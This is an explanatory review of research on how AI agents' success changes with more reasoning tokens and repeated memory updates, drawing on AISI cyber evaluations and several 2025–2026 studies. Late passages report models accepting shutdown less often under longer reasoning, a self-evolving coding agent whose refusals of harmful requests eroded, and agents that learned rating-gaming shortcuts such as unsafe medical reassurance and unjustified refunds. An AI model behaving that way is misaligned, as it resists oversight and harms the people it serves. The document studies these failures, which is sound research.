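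In the earlier notation, all of these methods estimate S(t₀, k₀, c₀) for new tasks or new models. This is useful to the company, which could rate its 500 test programs on the 18 scales, train a forest on the agent's 400 successes and 100 failures, and estimate the agent's probability of success on the bug that is holding up the release. The estimate would apply to an agent with 1 million tokens, no notes and no reviewer. To make a forecast for the agent it plans to use, the company would need to train on new results.

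## What more reasoning time does to success and failure

The company plans to raise its agent's limit from 1 million tokens per bug to 50 million. To predict the effect, it needs a *capability curve*, which gives the success rate at every reasoning budget. So far it has only taken measurements up to 1 million tokens.

An agent can use a larger token budget serially or in parallel. A *serial* budget goes into one long attempt, in which the agent can read more of the code, run more tests and revisit its mistakes. A *parallel* budget is divided among separate attempts, perhaps 50 of 1 million tokens each, and someone or something then has to choose among the results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds a third method, a search over half-finished attempts. The three methods differ so much in their statistics and ways of failing that matching token counts alone does not make two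 studies comparable. The t in S(t, k, c) therefore needs a note on how the agent uses its tokens.

### One score and many possible curves

Parallel attempts are easier to analyse, but their benefit depends on how the agent's chance of success varies across tasks, which its average score doesn't show. Suppose an agent scores 5% when it tries each task once, and its attempts are independent. If it has a 5% chance on every task, 50 attempts at each will solve 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ of them, or about 92%. If it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others, 50 attempts will solve ½ × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or just under 50%, and another 5,000 would add almost nothing.

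*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the agent's chance of solving a task in one attempt, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

where E is the average over all tasks. A single score reveals only the average of p, but the curve depends on how p is spread. Using the average in place of the spread gives too high a forecast whenever tasks differ in difficulty, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out, even if the attempts at each task are fully independent. Extra attempts are wasted on the easy tasks, which the agent has already solved, and achieve little on the hardest.

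*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that a formula based on a power law described the gain from repeated attempts for most of the tasks and models it examined, though some curves did not follow it closely. This was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at any one task shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proved that the curve averaged across tasks follows a power law if and only if the distribution of the tasks' success rates follows one near zero. The shape therefore comes from the hardest tasks, which the agent solves once in a thousand or a million attempts.

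If the share of unsolved tasks falls as a power law, n^(−α), where n is the number of attempts, then each halving of that share multiplies the number of attempts needed by 2^(1/α), according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). With α at 0.5, an agent that needs 100 attempts to reach some success rate needs 400 to halve its remaining failures and 1,600 to halve them again. If some tasks are wholly out of reach, the success rate will stay below 100% however many attempts the agent makes.

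This is a small piece of real theory, but it depends on how success rates vary among the hardest tasks, which is hard to measure without many attempts at each task. In a test with one attempt per task, a bug that the agent fixes once in a thousand tries looks the same as one it never fixes.

Like the first section's model of repeated attempts, the formula assumes that someone can recognise a success. Automatic tests can often confirm that a bug has been fixed. Without such a check, people commonly take the most frequent answer, which can be less accurate than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 51 attempts is right only about 7% of the time.

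### The curves that AISI measured

The most extensive measurements of how capability changes with reasoning time come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the UK government. Testers usually stop an agent after a modest number of tokens or turns. Until late 2025, this had little effect on measured success, because agents that had not succeeded early tended to get stuck. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true. AISI gave older and newer models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a set of hacking exercises, and the security company Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns on its own set. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same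 number of percentage points.

Gains of this kind are steady, but each one costs more than the last. AISI says a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Its success rate would then rise by about 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of tokens, and at that rate, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and testers need many of them.

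AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off. In the best single run, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network.

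AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why the curves rise so smoothly. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, with a lot of variation around the trend. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents complete another group of longer tasks. If a benchmark's tasks vary widely in length and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, its capability curve will be close to a straight line on that scale. The slope depends partly on which tasks are chosen, so a company whose bugs nearly all take a person little time is unlikely to see AISI's slope on its own software.

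A token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, which distorts time horizons. On AISI's hacking tasks, the estimated 80% horizon of the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. That is nearly three doublings from a change in the test alone. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so AISI's fitted trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. If a horizon doubled every five months under the lower limit, it would double about every three months under the higher one. Extending a horizon trend into the future therefore requires an assumption about how many tokens testers will allow.

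### Where extra tokens stop helping

Long attempts may help more with hacking than with most other tasks, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) applied one procedure to several kinds of work. The study ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same simple harness on five benchmarks. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if the model kept repeating itself. Each model made ten runs at each task. In five, the software reported after each submission whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed receipt.

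Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which appeared earlier, test work on software. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has difficult questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench consists of medical conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the token limit above the usual one. It then compares success when the whole budget goes into one run with success when ten runs share it and only one of them has to be right. (HealthBench gives partial credit, so there a run counts as right in the last two columns if it beats the median score.)

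| Benchmark | Usual limit and new limit, in tokens | Gain | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

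The two large gains are averages over models that differed a great deal, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The gains on software are small, but the table measures them from token limits that were already high. AISI's summary reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. These figures suggest that an agent like the company's would gain a good deal from the first tenfold increase in its token limit and very little from the last few doublings. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer and only 8% because it ran out of tokens, so a higher limit would have made no difference to most of them.

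Dividing the token budget among ten runs helped most on the two benchmarks that involve no tools or working environment. On the other three, a run needs many tokens to make progress, and ten runs beat one only with budgets near the top of the range, which meant at least 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. Parallel attempts also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A rule for dividing tokens that worked well with last year's model may therefore need to change for a newer one.

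The clearest plateau is on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that longer reasoning helps only when the extra attempts are varied and relevant and there is a reliable way to evaluate or combine them.

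The feedback experiment partly supports this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit again added 9.3 points when it had to judge its own answers and 25.2 points when the software marked them right or wrong. But on HealthBench, the software reported a score after every answer and a longer budget added only half a point, so a missing check can't be the whole reason for that plateau. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possibilities, including medical knowledge that the models lack, an automatic grader that has reached its limits, and a harness that doesn't suit the task. The explanation is plausible and useful as a rough guide, but nobody has yet used it to predict where the curve for a new benchmark will flatten.

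### Why a cumulative curve cannot fall

McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful from the moment it first produces a correct answer, whatever the model submits afterwards, so their curves can never fall. This is reasonable for a hacking exercise, where finding the hidden text once is enough. But a patient or programmer normally receives the model's last answer, which may be worse than an earlier one.

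They also rescored the runs without feedback, using only the first or last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. Success rates did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that had found a correct repair kept it. The agent imagined in the first section starts to rewrite working code when it has too much time. Models behaved similarly on the medical benchmark but have not, so far, done so on this test of software repair.

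Other studies have looked for the point at which more reasoning starts to do harm. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews experiments in which accuracy rose as reasoning got longer and then became unstable, sometimes because a model reached the right answer but changed it while checking. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) counted such changes for each problem and found that the harm began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

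### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. Their simplest questions have the form "You have an apple and an orange. How many fruits do you have?", with either irrelevant mathematics, such as a statement about probabilities, or irrelevant Python code inserted in the middle. The answer is always two. A variant imitates well-known puzzles. For example, a question may begin like the birthday paradox, with a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, and then ask how many rooms there are.

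For a more realistic task, the researchers asked models to predict students' grades from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. They also used 200 logic puzzles in which the solver works out from a list of clues who has which property.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In some tests they set a reasoning budget in the prompt. In others they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length of reasoning. The table shows the results for three of the nine models as reasoning grew longer.

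| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Mostly stable | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, when it chose its own length |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Improved with larger set budgets | No clear change |
| Predicting grades, without examples | Worse with larger set budgets | No clear trend | Worse with larger set budgets |
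| Logic puzzles | Uneven with set budgets, worse at its own length | Mostly noisy with set budgets, worse at its own length | Worse, above all at its own length |

The models' written reasoning suggests what went wrong. On the counting questions, they often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material, as if every detail in the prompt had to be used. On the imitation puzzles, they recognised the famous original and applied its complicated solution. Adding more distractions to these puzzles made o3 more accurate, apparently because the distractions made the original harder to recognise. When predicting grades, Opus 4 first relied on hours of study, the best predictor in the data, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as its reasoning lengthened. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

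If a model does worse when researchers raise its reasoning budget, the extra reasoning is a likely cause. The cause is less clear when the longest of five answers is the least accurate, since the model may have written more because it was already struggling. Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions declined under both methods. The evidence from the logic puzzles comes mostly from comparing answers of different lengths, so the longer reasoning there may be a result of the model's difficulty.

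Gema and colleagues also ran four standard arithmetic benchmarks, and accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Rechecking an ordinary arithmetic problem usually confirms the answer or catches a mistake. The new questions look much harder than they are, so a model that reasons for longer can be misled by the apparent difficulty. Stable accuracy on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that accuracy will be stable on another, even when both require only simple arithmetic.

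Longer reasoning can change behaviour as well as accuracy. One set of questions was about whether models would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed little or no trend. Questionnaire answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do, but a company that checked them only with short reasoning would have missed the change.

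### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

When accuracy falls, it makes a practical difference whether a model makes the same mistake in every run or a new one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Running one model many times on the same question makes it possible to split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance measures how far single runs scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

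Take a question with one right and one wrong option, and suppose the model picks the wrong one in a share w of its runs. If error is measured by squared differences, the squared bias is 2w², the variance is 2w(1 − w) and the total is 2w. Error-incoherence is then 1 − w. It is zero for a model that is wrong every time and 0.9 for one that is wrong in a tenth of its runs. (Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic measure of error, but they found the same patterns with squared differences.)

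This distinction is closely related to the 5% score example. If an agent has a small chance of success on every task, its failures vary from run to run and another attempt may succeed, but retrying is useless on a task it has no chance of solving. The match isn't exact, because a model's answers can vary from run to run and still all be wrong.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The more a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance between runs. Part of the reason is that models reason longer about harder questions. To remove this effect, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were still clearly less consistent than the shorter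 ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and made the errors of most models, though not Sonnet 4, slightly more consistent. So the company need not expect a higher limit to make its agent erratic, but it has reason to distrust a fix that took the agent much longer than fixes for comparable bugs usually take.

Larger models don't necessarily make more consistent errors. In the Qwen3 family, larger models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance as size increased, so the remaining errors were less consistent, although this trend was noisy. Bias also shrank faster than variance when the researchers trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point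 of a mathematical function.

Combining answers works better. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the example with two options and w at 0.1, the error of 0.20 consists of 0.02 from bias and 0.18 from variance. Averaging ten runs cuts the variance to 0.018 and the total to 0.038, but more averaging cannot bring the total below the 0.02 from bias.

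Averaging works only when runs have no lasting effects. The company can let ten agents work on ten copies of its software and compare the results, but if one of them deletes a branch from the only copy, averaging cannot restore it. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about actions in the world, which often cannot be undone.

They also conclude more broadly that very capable systems will more often fail through something like an industrial accident than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results give this only limited support, because all the main measurements use tasks with a known target. The researchers note that a badly chosen training objective would add a bias that such tasks do not reveal.

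### Long runs as chains of steps

An agent with 50 million tokens may take hundreds of actions on one bug. The simplest model treats them like the 20 tokens in the previous section's example, as a chain in which every step has to succeed. With n independent steps of reliability p, the whole run succeeds with probability

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and raising per-step reliability to 99.9% increases that to 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s as ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the per-step reliability. By this formula, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that barely raises scores on a benchmark of short tasks can thus make tasks ten times as long feasible.

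In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, replacing steps with the minutes a person would need. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents of that time rarely recovered from their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of METR's original paper, reports that models' 80% horizons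 are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a wider gap than the factor of about three that a constant failure rate implies.

The formula no longer holds if the agent can repair its errors. Suppose each step goes wrong 1% of the time, but the agent notices and fixes nine out of ten errors before they matter. Each step is then effectively 99.9% reliable, and success over 100 steps is 90% instead of 37%. This may explain why long attempts help most in software and hacking, where a failed test exposes the error.

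It also fails if errors cluster. Suppose the agent makes no errors on 90% of tasks but misunderstands the other 10%, where each step succeeds only 90% of the time. Average reliability per step is still 99%, but about 90% of 100-step runs succeed, because all the errors fall in the misunderstood tasks. Ignoring differences between tasks therefore makes the forecast too pessimistic for a chain of steps and too optimistic for repeated attempts, as in the example with the 5% score.

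Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a whole number assigned to it. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error.

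The models' accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen proportion of errors. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start because of the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect of errors *self-conditioning*, and suspect that it arises because training teaches a model to continue a text the way it began. Larger models were just as prone to it.

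Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes and could carry out far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If the simple formula applied to GPT-5, it would make about one error in 3,000 steps. R1 outperformed V3 because it uses its tokens differently, and no curve fitted to models that answer at once would have predicted the improvement.

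### Whether agents become more likely to fail as they go on

Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task, and the rate appeared to decline for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and stopped treating the failure rate as constant. A declining rate would mean that models succeed more often on very long tasks than he had thought, and less often on very short ones.

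But a mixture of tasks can also make the failure rate seem to fall with task length, even when it is constant on every task. If an agent's success rate halves with every hour of task length on half the tasks, and with every ten hours on the others, its average success rate drops to 50% at about 2.6 hours. With a single constant failure rate, it would reach 25% at 5.2 hours, but the mixture reaches 25% only at about 10 hours. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

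*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a time-horizon curve of METR's usual form cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within a task, however precise the measurements. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a comparable two-hour task succeeds. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than this, the risk of failure must be growing faster than task length.

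In the older of METR's two public data releases, double successes were too common for a constant or declining failure rate in all five of the leading models. In the newer release, Zhao found the same for three out of five when he compared runs from different batches. When he used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear effect. The results also depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that difficulty is spread the same way among short and long tasks. Even if the results are right, there are two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as a run proceeds, or tasks that take people longer may be harder for agents by more than the extra time suggests.

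*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measured agents step by step, also reports an accelerating failure rate, so the evidence now leans somewhat against the declining failure rate that Ord accepted. The disagreement matters most when a company needs high reliability, and hardly matters if it can tolerate an agent that fails half the time. Ord compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and found that one gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the other. A company that needs 99% success therefore cannot tell from the data whether to assign the agent one-minute or twenty-minute tasks.

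### Which of these failures remain in newer models

A failure can disappear with a new type of model, as self-conditioning did. It affected models that answered at once but not the reasoning models of 2025. The failures that Gema and colleagues found, however, occur in reasoning models and grow with the amount of reasoning. Neither that study nor the one by Hägele and colleagues included models released after May 2025. AISI's studies of newer models did not include the counting questions or the puzzles, so it is not known whether Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or later models would still get the counting questions wrong.

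The more general failure, in which a model reaches a correct answer and then loses it, still occurs. McFadyen and colleagues observed it in medical runs from a group of models released as late as March 2026. A small pilot suggested that a second model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing the best of the submitted answers.

Newer models have also improved unevenly. According to AISI, they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, even though their average score is higher. AISI has not yet published the detailed results, so it isn't clear how much of this is chance variation between runs. If the figure is confirmed, a company that replaces the model in its agent should expect the new version to fail to fix some bugs the old one could.

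## What repeated memory updates do to a tested system

Raising the token limit lets the agent work longer on each bug, but the agent still starts every bug in the same state. Notes carried from job to job change that starting state. To predict S(t₀, 200, c₀) from S(t₀, 0, c₀), the company would have to know what the 200 updates will contain, which depends on work the agent has not done yet.

### The memory loop

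Most agents that learn from notes follow the same loop. The agent works on a task, and the harness records the *episode*, meaning the agent's actions, their results and any feedback. In a step called *consolidation*, a language model, often the one that did the task, condenses the episode into a short lesson. The model then revises the stored notes by adding the lesson, merging it with similar ones, or rewording and deleting old entries. On the next task, the harness puts the entries that seem relevant, or all of them, in the prompt. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), the usual triggers for an update are the end of a task, an evaluation result or a contradiction between entries.

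In symbols, if mₖ is the store after k updates, eₖ the next episode and U the update procedure, then

mₖ₊₁ = U(mₖ, eₖ)

The episode eₖ depends on mₖ because the agent's notes influence what it does, and what it does becomes the material for its next note. The weights stay the same, but the model's output also depends on its prompt, so an agent with 200 notes may act quite differently from the agent in the test. The company tested the model with the empty store, m₀, before m₂₀₀ existed.

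The number k also describes a system less completely than a token limit does. Two copies of the agent could each finish 200 jobs and end up with different notes, because they received bugs in a different order or because one copy drew a wrong conclusion early. S(t₀, 200, c₀) is an average over many possible histories, and the company's agent will have only one of them.

Suppose a leftover file from an earlier build makes some tests fail, and the agent notes, "If tests fail right after an upgrade, clear the build cache." A later update shortens this to "If tests fail, clear the build cache." The new version still works after upgrades, but on other bugs it wastes time and occasionally deletes evidence the agent needed, even though nobody has changed the model or given it false information.

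### Good experience, poor lessons

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether updates do damage even when the experience behind them is sound. They built ARC-AGI Stream, which consists of coloured-grid puzzles in the style of the ARC-AGI benchmark. For each puzzle, the model gets ten pairs of grids and must write a Python function that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A generator makes the puzzles by combining six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with seven ways of changing them, such as recolouring or mirroring. The researchers therefore know which puzzles belong together and can tell when a model merges lessons that don't belong together.

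In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 received 400 puzzles one at a time, each with a correct solution, and had to condense each one into its store of lessons. It then attempted 50 new puzzles from the same six families and solved 43.2% of them. It solved 76.6% when the researchers skipped the condensing and put the raw puzzles and solutions in the prompt, and 38.6% with no memory at all. These are averages over ten runs. The 43.2% has a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, so it is unclear whether the lessons helped at all.

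The memory updates had helped earlier. The model solved 38.6% of the problems with no memory, 51.8% after 100 updates, and 41.0% after 200. Extending a straight line through the first two results would give a forecast of 91% after 400 updates.

To find the cause, the researchers ran the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what an update could do.

| What an update may do | Accuracy after 400 updates | Points regained |
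|---|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons (the default) | 43.2% | |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% | 6.8 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% | 20.8 |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% | 26.8 |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% | 33.4 |

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three sources of loss. Condensing an episode discards details, earlier lessons bias the wording of new ones, and repeated editing degrades old entries. They call editing the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support that. Forbidding edits regained 6.8 points, about one standard deviation of the default result, while also hiding the earlier lessons regained another 20. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the earlier lessons made the results slightly worse, and the store eventually outgrew the prompt because the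 model couldn't avoid duplicates. The remaining gap of 6.6 points may have little to do with condensing, since raw records written in ordinary language instead of code scored only 70.4%. The experiment shows that the updating procedure loses most of the value of good evidence, but how much each step contributes is less certain.

GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without memory, then spent ten rounds condensing the correct solutions to those same puzzles into memory. Afterwards it could solve only 10 of the 19. This probably overstates the damage, because a set of puzzles chosen for being solved will include some lucky successes. A larger test avoids this problem by running each of 33 puzzles ten times. The model solved an average of 58.5% per run without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates, and 38.5% after ten. It failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all of the last ten runs, although it had solved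 each of them at least half the time without memory. If it still had a 50% chance of solving such a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

When the researchers padded the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles, accuracy fell by less than four points, so a crowded prompt does not explain the decline. They also gave four stronger models full control over their own notes inside a general-purpose coding agent, and all four improved at first and then got worse.

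| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Picking the best result exaggerates the rise and fall somewhat, because the highest of several noisy measurements will usually be higher than the last. GPT-5.5's initial gain was only one puzzle out of 50. But the 22-point falls are too large to dismiss as an effect of this selection, and two models finished well below where they would have been without notes. Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain. The peaks came after 32 to 128 steps, so one model's peak could not have been used to decide when to stop another.

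### How errors of abstraction build up

A useful lesson has to cover the right set of cases, and the models got that set wrong. When Zhang and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 to condense eight puzzles at every step, it often merged puzzles from different families into one rule. The model could tell the families apart. When it was allowed to choose what to keep, it eventually assembled a clean set of records covering all six families, but this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles. Updating memory after every task means the model has to write a general rule long before it has seen enough cases to form one.

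Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply, as the note about the build cache did. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one type of task is to put an object somewhere, and another is to clean the object first. As the model condensed more episodes of one type, its lessons began to mislead it on the other. When the tasks are too similar, the lessons become too specific instead. After practicing repeatedly on one family of puzzles, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations, because its notes described the examples rather than the method.

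A single memory entry can harm an agent's performance. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought the product. The agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted that entry.

Later updates then work from the damaged entries. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping a particular condition from a note, and nothing restores it. The condition survives one rewrite 99% of the time, but 200 rewrites only 13% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a long chain of steps within one task, but here the losses build up across tasks, so no test of a single task can reveal them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent looks things up in a fixed set of documents, a mistaken retrieval affects one answer, whereas a mistake in a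 store that the agent rewrites stays and influences later entries.

A memory store gathers bad entries faster when it covers many kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues ran a series of 15 tasks from ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, and compared one store shared across the series with a new store for each task. A language model judged the entries, and by its ratings the shared store gathered overgeneral entries about five times as fast and useless ones about 20 times as fast. A company whose agent uses one set of notes for every kind of bug has the shared arrangement, which did worse in this comparison.

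### The same experience on a different schedule

If condensing causes the damage, the schedule of updates should matter even when the experience is the same. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two update schedules in *MemTools*, a software framework for comparing memory systems. They used Agent Workflow Memory, a method that condenses past runs into reusable routines. On ALFWorld, it scored 40.30 when it processed its experience in one batch and 33.58 when its updates alternated with tasks.

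Zhao and colleagues reasonably attribute the whole difference to timing, but an agent that learns as it works has few notes for its first tasks, so its average would be lower even if every update were perfect. The difference is also small. Both percentages exactly match whole numbers of successes on ALFWorld's usual set of 134 test tasks, 54 and 45, and much of a nine-task gap could be due to luck.

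Zhang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they finished building both stores before testing either. On ALFWorld, the store built through successive updates scored 17 to 38 points lower than the one built in a single pass over the same episodes. So a developer who tests a memory method on a store built in one pass has not tested the version customers will run, which has to be updated as work arrives.

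Agents may get worse at old tasks when they start learning a new kind of task. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) let two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, build up notes on three areas of school mathematics and then on geometry. Average accuracy in the three older areas fell from 83.9% to 81.6% after the geometry updates. When the researchers protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful, it fell only to 83.3%. They used one random seed and 30 training problems per area, so the loss of 2.3 points is suggestive at best. It is also far smaller than the losses in ARC-AGI Stream. This may be because old notes on probability and new ones on geometry interfere less than the closely related puzzle families do, but nobody has tested that explanation.

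The study also gives a mathematical account of forgetting. If a system's state can change smoothly, and it is already as good as it can be on the old tasks, a small step towards the new tasks raises its error on the old ones by approximately

(η² / 2) gᵀHg

Here η is the size of the step, g is the direction that most helps with the new tasks, and H describes how steeply the old-task error rises in each direction. Damage therefore depends on whether new learning moves the system in a direction that the old tasks are sensitive to, and it shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller. The formula suits training, which adjusts weights by tiny amounts, but it doesn't suit a text store, where a small edit such as deleting the word "not" from a note can reverse what the agent does.

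### Safety behaviour before and after

Lessons drawn from ordinary work can also weaken an agent's refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of requests made with the strategies were neither refused nor successful. The strategies came from fixing bugs, so a company checking them for harmful content might well have found none.

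Shao and colleagues also studied agents that learn to repeat whatever earned good ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent had a memory of past actions and their ratings, in which a shortcut had tended to rate well. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had been rated well told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Averaged over the models tested, the agents acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the memory. Because the researchers designed the histories to reward the shortcut, the figure shows how easily such a history can mislead an agent but gives little evidence of how often one would arise in normal use.

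To see a history develop by itself, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, and gave the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. They found in the logs that between those two checks the agent had granted a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one, and had received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings and started to offer them freely.

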